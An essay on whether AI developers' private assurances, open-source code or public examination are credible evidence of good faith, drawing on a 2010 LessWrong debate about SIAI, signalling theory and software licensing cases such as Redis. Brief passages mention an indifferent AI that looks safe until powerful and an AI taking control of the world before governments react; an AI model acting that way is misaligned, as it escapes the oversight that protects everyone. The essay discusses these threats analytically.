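# Public examination, open-source code and private assurances from organisations building safe advanced AI

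## What is being asked, and where did the dispute begin?

Several organisations that build advanced artificial intelligence, or hope to, say that they will do it safely and for everyone's benefit. Outsiders have to decide how far to believe them. Should such an organisation have to submit to public examination? Is releasing its code under an open-source licence better evidence of good faith than its word? These questions now concern companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were raised together, in almost these terms, in December 2010 about a small Californian non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI).

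The dispute began on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, in a thread titled *Best career models for doing research?*. Someone in Finland had started the thread by asking whether to do research inside a university or do it alone while living on part-time journalism. The conversation moved on to comments about a thought experiment on future AI, which participants had noticed were disappearing from the site. One participant argued that transparency was the right policy even if it had bad consequences.

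One commenter then wrote that if SIAI was going to be the one to solve the problem of safe AI, it should be open to public examination, "especially if they ask for money". The commenter had looked for published work on SIAI's central proposal and found two papers in six years. Someone replied that this asked too much of a tiny group facing a huge problem. Another participant said they had received assurances that SIAI would make significant efforts to avoid doing "nasty things". They believed these assurances, and thought sincere private assurances were the best anyone could hope for from SIAI or any rival. Someone answered incredulously that open-source code under a permissive licence was the traditional signal that a developer would not "run off into the sunset with the fruits of a programming effort", and that private assurances were worth next to nothing by comparison.

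SIAI lived on donations and spent them on research, education and conferences. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that can improve their own design leave human intelligence far behind. Its main approach was to promote "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while the system rewrites itself. As for what such an AI should do, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. (SIAI later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

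The commenters of 2010 were arguing about code that nobody had written. SIAI told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it was still laying "the basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. SIAI could have promised to publish the code under an open licence once it existed, but that promise would itself have been an assurance.

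### Code, assurances and examination

Source code is the text of a program in the form that programmers read and edit. An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute that code. A permissive licence, the kind the 2010 commenter had in mind, also lets people build closed products from it. In 2010 people could use "the code" to mean the whole system, but a modern AI model gets its behaviour mostly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer can publish the code and keep the weights private, or do the reverse.

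A private assurance is a developer's statement of intent that outsiders can neither check nor enforce. It is still private in this sense if the company publishes it on its front page. Public examination is scrutiny of an organisation's finances, governance, plans, research or systems, with findings that anyone can read. Inspectors may base those findings on material that stays confidential.

An organisation can therefore undergo examination without publishing any code. SIAI did so in the 2011 interview, when it answered GiveWell's questions about salaries and yearly spending, and the answers were published online.

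The donors' reasons for wanting this kind of scrutiny were already circulating. In June 2010 Dario Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton and now the head of Anthropic, explained why he had given $10,000 to a charity that improves vaccine deliveries rather than to a tuberculosis programme that was, by his own values, two or three times more cost-effective. Amodei argued in *My donation for 2009* that complex undertakings go wrong by default. He could follow the vaccine charity's work from the delivery van to the clinic refrigerator, but the tuberculosis drugs passed through layers of government that he could not see into. That August a LessWrong post, *Transparency and Accountability*, took his argument as a reason to "assume the worst" of charities that donors cannot inspect, and applied it to SIAI. This went further than Amodei, who had marked the opaque charity down heavily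 but would have been about equally inclined to fund either one on execution and cost-effectiveness alone.

SIAI is also an example of an organisation that supported open code but kept its own plans private. In 2008 it helped to fund OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Ben Goertzel, whose company was the other funder, described this in an October 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Anyone could read OpenCog's code, but they would have learned nothing from it about what Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, had in mind. A participant in another LessWrong thread about SIAI, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, described him as "reluctant to release work that he thinks is relevant to building AGI" and counted SIAI's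 secrecy among its big problems. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate things to be open about, and a developer can disclose one without disclosing the rest.

### Capture, error and misuse

People in the 2010 thread often talked past one another because they were afraid of different things.

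The comment about licences concerned capture, where a developer says its work is for everyone and then keeps the profit or the power. SIAI's published writings could not settle that worry because, as one sceptic pointed out, a person who wanted to shape the future to their own liking would write the same reassuring papers. Another participant thought there was little to fear, arguing that a Friendly AI which treated everybody equally would leave its creator so well off that rigging it would not be worth the risk of being discovered or of adding a bug. This argument holds only if the AI brings almost unlimited abundance, so it does not apply to a company whose product is merely very profitable.

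A catastrophic mistake, on the other hand, does not require bad faith. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the danger to come from an indifferent AI, which might use up resources that people need to live while pursuing some goal of its own, and might look safe until it was powerful. Yudkowsky had already written in 2004 that without a technical solution the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". If so, even a sincere assurance about motives does not address this fear. One LessWrong participant said that Yudkowsky's word would not be enough to show that a self-improving AI was friendly. An open licence does not help by itself either. Competent people need to read the design, which they can do without permission to reuse it.

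Another fear is that other people will misuse what a developer releases. Publication increases this risk because, as a critic of open-source AGI objected in the thread, everyone who receives the code can launch it. The participant who saw little to fear from selfish creators wanted many qualified readers to check for bugs, but thought news that a powerful AI was nearly finished would attract spies and meddlers. That participant ultimately favoured secrecy as the default.

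A remedy for one of these fears can make another worse. An open licence protects against capture by letting others reuse the code, but someone worried about misuse wants to prevent that reuse. Someone who fears only a mistake might be content with a dozen well-chosen reviewers and no publication. "Should SIAI be open?" was several questions, and the people asking it seldom said which harm they had in mind.

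### Hibbard's case for open source

Bill Hibbard, a software developer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had been arguing with SIAI about trust for years before the LessWrong thread. In its early guidelines on Friendly AI, SIAI said that government regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the safety problem. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) replied that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He also doubted that the researchers' intentions would matter much, because the largest AIs would belong to corporations, which would build them to value profit, and governments, which would build them to value political and military power. At the time, he proposed a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with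 an agency to monitor AI development.

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argues for publishing the AI design itself. Modern societies are specialised, he says, so they hand decisions to experts who act for other people, as legislators do for voters and executives for shareholders. These experts may serve themselves instead, which he calls corruption. An essential guard against it is transparency, meaning that the people represented learn what their agents decide and in what circumstances. He then argues that the designers of superhuman AI, and those who control the money for it, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everyone so profoundly. They are not yet regarded that way in law or by the public, and the stakes will make the temptation to serve themselves intense. Once the law does recognise them as humanity's agents, he concludes, preventing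 corruption will require transparency, which includes an open-source design.

The agency argument is open to doubt in two places. First, an organisation can affect people without acting on their behalf. A factory that pollutes a river does not become the agent of everyone downstream, and the law restrains it by other means. Second, even clear agents rarely have to hand over everything they make. Shareholders receive a company's accounts but no licence to copy its products. The agency argument supports a public claim to know what AI designers are doing, but a right to reuse their code needs further justification.

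Hibbard comes closest to giving a reason to prefer open code to mere inspection when he discusses weapons. He grants that humanity has arguably gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. But he argues that an elite that used such weapons would destroy productive capacity and lose its own legitimacy, so it has reason to hold back. An elite with a superhuman AI could use it selfishly, lose nothing and grow stronger, and could also use it to stop anyone else from building one. If that is right, watching the designers would not much help people who had no means of building an alternative. Open code could give them that means, but only if they had the computers and skill to use it.

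Hibbard argued that open publication would help catch errors because more people could look for them. Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical proof that an AI would stay friendly however far it evolved. The AI researcher Shane Legg had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI's intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, arguing that intentions have to take effect in the physical world, so a guarantee about them also requires a guarantee about the world. Without such a guarantee, he thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even with a proof, he argued, open publication would be the best way to find its errors, and a large community could check that the actual design meets the conditions the proof assumes.

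SIAI did not give way on the narrower claim. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Garry Kasparov, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote two years later, but an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. The example rather helps Hibbard. It places the guarantee in something that a reader finds in the program, so outsiders who have not read the program, and do not know anyone who has, are back to taking the developer's word. (It also assumes a program whose purpose is legible in its text, which is seldom true of a model's weights.)

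Jamais Cascio had already expressed the hope that many readers will catch what a few miss. In IEET's *Open the Future* in 2004, he argued that broad access to powerful technologies would let millions of people look for dangerous flaws, and cited free software as the precedent. Both writers count the people who could read a design, but errors come to light only when someone competent does read it, and an open licence does not ensure that anyone will.

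Hibbard also had political reasons for favouring openness. He expected a strenuous public fight over AI, and thought that open designs would set a cooperative tone and reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He was puzzled by SIAI, whose long-time leader had, as he saw it, expressed contempt for public opinion and politics while maintaining that AI must obey strict constraints for the world to avoid disaster. Hibbard asked who would enforce the constraints if not governments, and whether SIAI meant to build an AI that took control of the world before governments had time to react. He acknowledged that SIAI's leadership was becoming more diffuse and that it was sponsoring OpenCog. He discussed misuse only briefly, trusting benign developers to outcompete malicious ones. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016)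 was still working for overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects.

Hibbard's evidence came from his own career. In 1989 he released Vis5D, by his account the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation, and he followed it with two more, VisAD and Cave5D. None of his fears about giving the code away came true. Users were generous, and the mailing lists had some foolishness but never a flame war, while a proprietary system in his own department caused mistrust and technical trouble. Hibbard calls this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only how people behave when they share a tool for displaying data. It lends some support to what he says about cooperation, but it has hardly any bearing on corruption, because nobody could have gained power over other people by keeping Vis5D to themselves.

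## When does a promise or an open licence count as evidence?

Outsiders can judge a developer's intentions only from what it says and does. A statement or act counts in its favour only to the extent that a faithful developer, which will share the benefits as it says it will, is more likely to produce it than an unfaithful one, which means to keep them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, mostly using the examples of bargainers and job applicants, and their results support part of what the 2010 commenter said in dismissing private assurances as evidence.

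### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot be verified. A private assurance fits this description, but it can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain why with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, that does not. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the truth and Rayco can believe her, because misplacing her would hurt them both. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, she will want that job whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing when she claims to be able.

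Two tests apply to statements about future conduct. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what she said. If a woman tells a friend which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests, since she wants him there only if she is going, and expecting him there makes her want to go. "We will share the benefits with everyone" fails both. A developer that planned to keep the benefits would want the public to believe this just as much, and being believed would give the developer no new reason to share.

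A promise to be careful is better evidence than a promise not to self-deal. The people who build a dangerous AI would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so their interests overlap with the public's in a way that they do not over money or power. The LessWrong participant who believed SIAI's assurances about avoiding "nasty things" had better reason to do so if those things were accidents than if they were acts of self-dealing.

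Competition weakens even this shared interest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies may take less care than they would prefer, because care takes time and a rival may finish first. Each company might sincerely want everybody to be careful and still take less care itself if it expected the others to do so.

Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar game, in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. A hunter who announces that she will hunt stag has reason to do so if she thinks the other believes her. But she would also want him to believe her if she secretly planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then have the rabbits to herself. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such announcements achieve nothing. Farrell and Rabin suspect that they help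 a good deal, and add that real people lie less than game theory suggests they should. An assurance about sharing the benefits is therefore weak evidence, though probably better than none.

### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn about applicants whose word it had no reason to trust. His main example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Education does not make anyone more productive, but an amount y of it costs workers in the first group y and workers in the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

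Getting the required education, y*, therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers won't get it if y* is above 1, because it costs them y*. The more productive workers will get it if y* is below 2, because it costs them only half of y*. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer finds that every educated worker it hires is more productive, as it believed.

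The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish its code under an open licence. Let B be the value of being trusted, in donations, recruits, customers or lighter regulation. Publishing separates faithful developers from unfaithful ones when

cost to a faithful developer < B < cost to an unfaithful developer.

Publishing under an open licence probably costs an unfaithful developer more than a faithful one, because it gives rivals the means to compete away profit that only the unfaithful developer planned to keep. This cost falls on the conduct that worried the 2010 commenter, so an open licence is a better candidate for a signal than an equally expensive gesture, such as a large gift to charity.

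But the costs also depend on things unrelated to good faith. A company that makes its money from hardware, or one well behind its competitors, may lose little by publishing, whatever it intends. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because its cost may be related to one kind of ability and not to another. Open code might similarly be a good signal of a company's business model but a poor one of its intentions. The condition also assumes that trust is worth the same to both kinds of developer. If an unfaithful developer can use the public's trust to gain far more than a faithful one would want, it will accept a greater loss to get it.

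Signalling may also fail because every available signal is too small or too large. If Spence's workers could choose only one or three units of education, neither amount would work as a signal. One unit would not set the better workers apart, and three would be a greater burden to them than the higher wage was worth. An AI developer may be in this position if it can publish either a minor tool, which anyone would give away, or its entire system, which a faithful developer might consider too dangerous to release.

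Spence also found equilibria in which every worker gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. Workers keep getting it because the employer would assume the worst of anyone who didn't. Statements of AI ethics seem similar. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 count of more than 80 organisations that had adopted ethics principles, with more joining since. A developer without any principles might arouse suspicion, but having them does little to set a developer apart, because the organisations that have adopted them vary so widely.

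### An invented example

Suppose 100 out of 200 developers are faithful. An observer who knows nothing else about a developer would give it a 50% chance of being faithful. These numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

All 100 faithful developers give an assurance, and so do 90 of the unfaithful ones. Of the 190 that give one, 100 are faithful, so an assurance raises the chance that a developer is faithful only to about 53%. If 60 of the faithful developers publish their code but only 10 of the unfaithful ones do, then 60 of the 70 that publish are faithful, or about 86%.

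| What the observer sees | Faithful developers (of 100) | Unfaithful developers (of 100) | Chance that the developer is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives an assurance | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| It publishes its code | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| It does not publish | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| It publishes, though safety worries deter most faithful developers | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| It does not publish, and safety worries deter most faithful developers | 85 | 90 | 49% |

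The last two rows show what happens if most faithful developers come to think that publishing is dangerous. Only 15 of them now publish, so unfaithful developers make up a larger share of those who do, and publication becomes much weaker evidence. Silence becomes almost no evidence, since it lowers the observer's confidence that a developer is faithful only from 50% to 49%. An observer who knew that SIAI was afraid of releasing dangerous work could infer very little about its motives from its secrecy about its plans.

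The starting point also matters. If only one developer in ten were faithful, then under the original rates, publication would raise the chance that a developer was faithful from 10% to 40%, and an assurance would raise it to about 11%. A suspicious observer could accept that open code is good evidence and still think the developer was probably unfaithful.

### Signal or safeguard?

A LessWrong participant proposed a version of this theory in 2010, arguing that well-meaning AI groups should form a large cooperative network to reach the goal first, and that they could recognise one another by sharing their work. The participant wrote that a credible signal requires a sacrifice, and that sharing is both a sacrifice and relevant. Groups that kept secrets would look selfish to those that shared and get no technical help from them. Unscrupulous groups would obtain some source code, but the participant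 thought well-meaning groups would still be far better off than if everyone were secretive.

A network like this makes trust more valuable, which gives groups more reason to fake trustworthiness. The participant expected bad groups to pretend to be good ones, and thought some might have to convince themselves first, because people are good at spotting liars. If so, a sincere assurance is weaker evidence than it seems. A group could also gain entry by sharing what it could give away with little loss and withholding the part that mattered. To prevent this, the other members would need to know what it was withholding, which they could not learn from what it shared.

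The same participant thought that open source had a good record in ordinary software, where many of the worst abuses seemed to come from vendors of closed products. The participant's explanation was that users of an open project can fork it, which means taking the published code and carrying on without the original developer. A critic replied that this had the causality backwards, and that open projects behave better because the sorts of organisations that would be abusive do not open their code. The critic added that if an unethical AI is already running, having a copy of its code will not save anyone. The first participant answered that people with good software of their own would at least be better able to defend themselves.

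The critic meant to undermine the case for open source, but the reply supports the 2010 claim about licences as signals. If abusive organisations seldom publish, then an organisation that does publish is probably not abusive, as in the second row of the table. The reply does undermine the idea that the licence is a safeguard, because on the critic's account the licence has not made anyone behave better, and an abusive organisation that had one would still be abusive.

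The distinction matters most when someone proposes to make openness compulsory. If every developer had to publish, publication would no longer distinguish faithful developers from the rest, just as Spence's employer learns nothing from education once everybody has it. The licence would still impose whatever restraint it does now, and the case for compulsion would have to rest on that. Public enthusiasm could have a similar effect more slowly, by rewarding openness so well that unfaithful developers published too. Both participants were generalising from ordinary software and offered no figures, and their generalisations are less safe in an industry where a reputation for openness could be worth billions of dollars.

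### Commitment

A signal reveals what a developer is already like, whereas a commitment changes what it will have reason to do later, whatever it is like. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described commitment as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so would not prove it, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with someone else that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller would have reason to believe him.

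Promises need similar support. Schelling observed that a corporation's "right" to be sued lets it borrow money or sign a contract, because the other party has recourse if the corporation breaks its word. Where nobody can enforce a promise, the parties may have to remove the temptation to break it. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless.

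Publishing code commits a developer to a limited extent, because once enough people have copies, the developer can no longer keep that version to itself. But it does not oblige the developer to publish its next system, and a developer that expects to make its money from the next system may be willing to give away the current one.

Scholars of international relations classify signals by when the sender bears the cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) starts from two established types: sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever happens, and tied hands, which impose a cost only if the sender breaks its promise. Publishing code is mostly a sunk cost, while a promise backed by a penalty ties the developer's hands. Tied hands should appeal to a developer that intends to keep its promise but has safety worries, since it can keep its code private and bears no cost unless it breaks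 the promise. A 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI and adds two more types: costs borne in instalments, such as continuing verification of a company's systems, and costs the sender can later recoup, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret. The brief warns that using transparency as a signal can conflict with privacy and security.

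Advanced AI also creates difficulties that Schelling's house buyer did not face. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify a "power shift" problem, in which a sacrifice that seems large today may be trivial compared with what the sender could gain once it has powerful AI. An aggressive state could therefore make the sacrifice, act with restraint and wait. They also identify a "type shift" problem, in which intentions change as new people take over or as the prospect of power affects those already in charge.

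Both problems apply to companies. If an unfaithful developer expects an enormous gain at the end, it will make almost any sacrifice to be trusted until then. And a signal that perfectly identified the faithful developers of 2026 might be a poor guide to how the same companies would behave under different leaders ten years later. An open licence on current code does little about either problem.

Patell and Guest consider foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make the abuse difficult or impossible, but some of the more effective mechanisms they discuss depend on technology that does not exist yet. They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. A rival that doubts whether overwhelming power is attainable may need only a modest increase in confidence to refrain from attacking. Similarly, a donor deciding whether to give $100 to an AI developer can act on much weaker evidence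 than a government deciding whether to let that developer build something that could overpower the state.

### How an assurance becomes informative

A developer that will not publish its code can still make its promises more credible. Suppose someone will detect a breach with probability p, and the developer will then lose L through fines, lost business or damage to its reputation. For an unfaithful developer, a false promise is worth making only if its benefit, B, is greater than p × L. The expected penalty deters unfaithful developers, as the cost of publishing did before. If there is no chance of detection, or no penalty, p × L is zero and the promise is cheap talk again.

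People can tell whether a promise has been broken only if it is specific. Schelling gives the example of the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan. In 1950 the agency announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was not very believable. A promise to "put safety first" has the same defect. If an organisation instead promises to publish the results of a named set of tests before each release, anyone can see whether it has done so.

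The most thorough early attempt to apply this to AI was *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), written by 59 researchers, several of them at OpenAI. They argued that ethics principles were not enough, because the principles were not binding and outsiders could seldom tell whether a developer was following them. They pointed out that people trust aircraft manufacturers because of the laws, institutions and technical standards behind their safety publicity, not because of the publicity itself. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments.

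Their proposals were meant to supply that evidence, and the four below do not require an open licence. Independent auditors could examine developers' claims, and developers could pay outsiders who found flaws in their systems. Records kept during development would help investigators trace the cause of an accident. Precise measurement of computing power would let outsiders check a company's account of how it used its machines.

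Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that verification would not be enough. Some important claims cannot be verified, and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. In their 2021 follow-up, Avin and colleagues added that an audit builds trust only if people trust the auditor and if failing has real consequences. They also placed concerns about developers' motives mostly outside the scope of their mechanisms. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about capture, since an auditor can establish what a company has done with its computers but not what its directors would do with a monopoly. An audit is still an improvement on an assurance, because it can check the company's past conduct.

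A record of kept promises is further evidence. Schelling suggested that two parties who would not trust each other with a million dollars might begin with a series of small exchanges, so that neither ever risked much. A developer could likewise make a series of small promises that outsiders can check.

In the invented example, suppose that all 100 faithful developers make such a promise, but the threat of a penalty deters half of the unfaithful ones that would otherwise have joined them, leaving 45. A developer that makes the promise then has about a 69% chance of being faithful, compared with 53% for one that gives only an unsupported assurance. If 36 of the 45 break the promise and are caught, the chance rises to about 92% for a developer that passes the check. But if the unfaithful developers have not yet had any reason to break the promise, they all pass and the figure stays at 69%, so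 a clean record is much stronger evidence when keeping the promise meant giving something up.

Most voluntary disclosure by AI companies began when they had relatively little to lose by it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that studies national security, reported that the companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the American government were already running into difficulties. It expected these commitments to become insufficient as companies had more to lose from transparency.

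## Does an open-source licence stop a developer from keeping the benefits?

Publishing code commits a developer only for the version it has released, and the licence sets out what other people may do with that version. An AI developer can publish all its code and still earn most of the money, because the code is a small part of what its customers pay for.

### What a licence binds

Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Scope of Open Source Licensing*, compare an open-source licence to a landowner's permission for hikers to use a path. The owner of a project can change its licence without consulting users, just as the landowner can fence off the path without consulting hikers. But the owner probably cannot impose the new terms on people who received the code under the old ones. A company that built a product on an earlier version can keep selling it, and anyone who dislikes the new terms can fork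 the last open version.

How easily a developer can change the licence for future versions, known as relicensing, depends partly on who holds the copyright. Some companies require outside contributors to transfer the copyright in their work to the company, which can then relicense the whole project alone. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, thousands of contributors own the parts they wrote. Lerner and Tirole point out that any one of them could probably block a change of licence, unless somebody rewrote that person's code.

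A developer can limit its own power to change a licence by letting contributors keep the copyright in their code. In *Announcing our formal commitment to open technology*, 2i2c, a non-profit that provides computing infrastructure, promised never to require contributors to assign their copyright to it, to make its licences much harder to change later. Two-thirds of its staff can vote to drop the policy, but the vote would not give 2i2c the copyright in code that outsiders had already contributed.

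Copyright spread across many contributors restrains a developer much less if the licence is permissive. Such a licence already lets anyone, including the developer, use the contributions in a closed product, so a contributor who objects cannot prevent this by refusing permission.

| | One owner holds the copyright | Many contributors hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Anyone can sell a closed version, including the owner | Anyone can sell a closed version, including the lead developer |
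| Copyleft licence | Only the owner can sell a closed version | Nobody can, unless all the contributors agree or someone rewrites the missing parts |

The permissive licence that the 2010 commenter recommended still lets a developer keep the benefits of the work, as the top row of the table shows. The developer can take the published code, improve it in private and sell the result. Other people can do the same, so the developer has no monopoly on the old version, but nobody else has a right to the developer's improvements.

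Copyleft fits the commenter's purpose better, and programmers invented it to deal with this kind of conduct. Lerner and Tirole recount that by the early 1980s some companies had invited outsiders to contribute code and then claimed rights over the result. Other people had added a little code to a freely shared program and sold it as their own. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, responded with the licence now known as the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to license it under the same terms. Gaudeul (2005) writes that the GPL makes software a pure public good, while the permissive BSD licence does not change its economic nature.

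But copyleft restrains a developer only when other people own some of the code. A sole owner needs no licence to use its own code, so it can offer the program to the public under the GPL and also sell a closed version, which nobody else may do. LWN, a news site about free software, reported a speaker's complaint that this "asymmetry" recurs throughout the history of open source, and that companies had used copyleft to move code out of the commons. A permissive licence at least lets rivals sell closed versions too, which may reduce the owner's profit. So the 2010 commenter's preference for a permissive licence is defensible when one company owns all the code.

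The ordinary GPL also has a gap for online services. The duty to share applies when someone distributes a modified program, and a company that runs it on its own servers doesn't distribute it. A stricter version, the Affero GPL or AGPL, requires the company to offer its modified code to people who use the program over a network, but the company may still keep all the revenue. Redis (2018), the company behind a widely used database of the same name, said it dropped the AGPL from its add-on modules partly because the licence did not stop cloud companies such as Amazon from selling services based on them.

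### Why a developer would choose copyleft

Lerner and Tirole's model explains why a developer might accept copyleft's restrictions. In the model, a developer decides whether to open a program's source code and under which licence, and a community of programmers decides whether to work on it. The variable c represents how restrictive the licence is, from low for a permissive licence to high for the GPL.

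A permissive licence exposes the programmers to what the paper calls hijacking, in which a company adds some closed code to the open program and makes the combined version proprietary. The original remains open, but the closed version may come to dominate the market, and the contributors may have to pay for a program they helped to write. A restrictive licence protects them from this, so c counts as a benefit in the model. But it also reduces π(c), the profit from related products and services.

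If the programmers join, the developer receives

a + c + βπ(c),

where a is the project's general appeal, including the recognition and enjoyment that come from working on it, and β is the weight the developer gives to money. The programmers join if

a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ U.

Here b is their particular enthusiasm for the project, which the developer cannot predict, α is the weight they give to money, and U is what they could get by spending their time on something else. Lerner and Tirole assume that β is at least as large as α, because commercial gains tend to go to the project's leaders. If p(c) is the probability that the programmers join and V is what the developer could get by keeping the program closed, the developer opens it when, for the best available choice of c,

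p(c)[a + c + βπ(c)] ≥ V.

As an invented example, suppose a = 2, β = 1 and α = 0, so the programmers do not care about money. A permissive licence has c = 0 and brings a profit of 4, while copyleft has c = 1 and brings a profit of 1. If the programmers join, the developer gets 6 under the permissive licence and 4 under copyleft.

Suppose the programmers trust the developer and join with a probability of 80% under the permissive licence and 100% under copyleft. The developer chooses the permissive licence, which is worth 4.8 to it, over copyleft, which is worth 4. If the programmers distrust the developer and the probabilities fall to 30% and 50%, the developer chooses copyleft, which is now worth 2, over the permissive licence, which is worth 1.8. If a closed product would be worth 3, the developer opens its program only if the programmers trust it.

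On this account, a permissive licence may show that contributors already trust a developer, while copyleft is a concession to contributors who do not. Netscape had to make this concession when it opened its web browser as the Mozilla project. Its first licence drew protests, and Netscape, fearing that the project would fail, replaced it with a more restrictive one.

In the model, a company well behind its competitors has little to lose by publishing its program because the program's V is low. Lerner and Tirole's conversations suggested that lagging companies often opened their projects hoping that outside programmers would help them catch up.

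They tested the model on 38,610 open-source projects listed in May 2002 on the hosting site SourceForge. Nearly three-quarters of the licences were GPLs. As the model predicted, restrictive licences were more common for programs aimed at ordinary users, which offer contributors less chance to impress other programmers. The test closest to the question of trust gave a weaker result. The 51 projects they identified as having begun as companies' proprietary software had somewhat more restrictive licences, but the difference was never statistically significant.

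The paper's abstract says that projects with restrictive licences get fewer contributions, and its results support this, although its introduction says the opposite. Among 9,257 projects with recorded activity, those entirely under the GPL or similarly restrictive licences averaged 2.7 registered developers, and the rest averaged 3.5. A gap of about 0.6 remained after adjusting for the type of project. This does not show that restrictive licences deter developers, because the paper's model predicts that less attractive projects will choose them in the first place.

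A count of contributors also leaves out why they contribute. In *Reconciling Rent-Seekers and Donators*, Franck and Jungwirth (2003) distinguish people who expect some return on their work from people who donate it. They argue that open source's main institutional innovation was a form of governance that lets the first group profit "without crowding out donations" from the second. *Open Source aus ökonomischer Sicht* (Franck, 2003) makes the same argument and lists the GPL and property rights among its subjects.

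Under a copyleft licence, a company may sell support for a program built from donated code, but it cannot turn that code into a closed product, so the donors have less reason to feel cheated. SIAI's supporters mostly gave money, though, and a software licence gives a donor no control over how an organisation spends that money.

### What happened when owners changed the licence

Redis is a direct test of a permissive licence combined with a written assurance. In August 2018, after the change to its add-on modules caused alarm, the company wrote of the main program's licence: "It is BSD and will always remain BSD." Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, had said much the same on his blog, antirez. LWN noted at the time that an agreement with at least some contributors might allow the company to relicense, and that the assurance "may not be ironclad". In March 2024 the company moved new versions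 to two licences that do not meet the open-source definition. It said that cloud companies could no longer sell Redis as a service without paying for it.

Companies have made about 18 such changes since 2018, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024). Foster studied three that led to lasting forks, involving Redis, Elasticsearch (a search engine owned by Elastic) and Terraform (HashiCorp's tool for managing cloud infrastructure). She collected each program's commits, which are saved changes to the code, and identified the employers of the people who made them, often by searching by hand. She then compared the year before each licence change with the year after, or with the following six months for Redis.

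The table counts people who made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects.

| Project and year of relicensing | Owner's employees, before and after | Outsiders, before and after | Contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, 2021 | 67, then 65 | 3, then 2 | OpenSearch: 9 in the first year, 7 of them at Amazon |
| Terraform, 2023 | 21, then 24 | 2, then 2 | OpenTofu: 31 in the first year, at 11 organisations |
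| Redis, 2024 | 6, then 7 | 12, then 0 | Valkey: 29 in the first six months, at 10 companies |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost hardly any contributors because they had hardly any outside contributors. Redis lost all twelve of its regular outside contributors, who had made 54% of the commits but only 12% of the added lines in the year before the licence change. Of the first 29 contributors to Valkey, a fork of Redis, 18 had worked on Redis. One of them was Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer on Redis's core team, who learned that she was no longer a maintainer when the company removed her name from the project's governance page. DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license* covers the 2025 conference where she described this.

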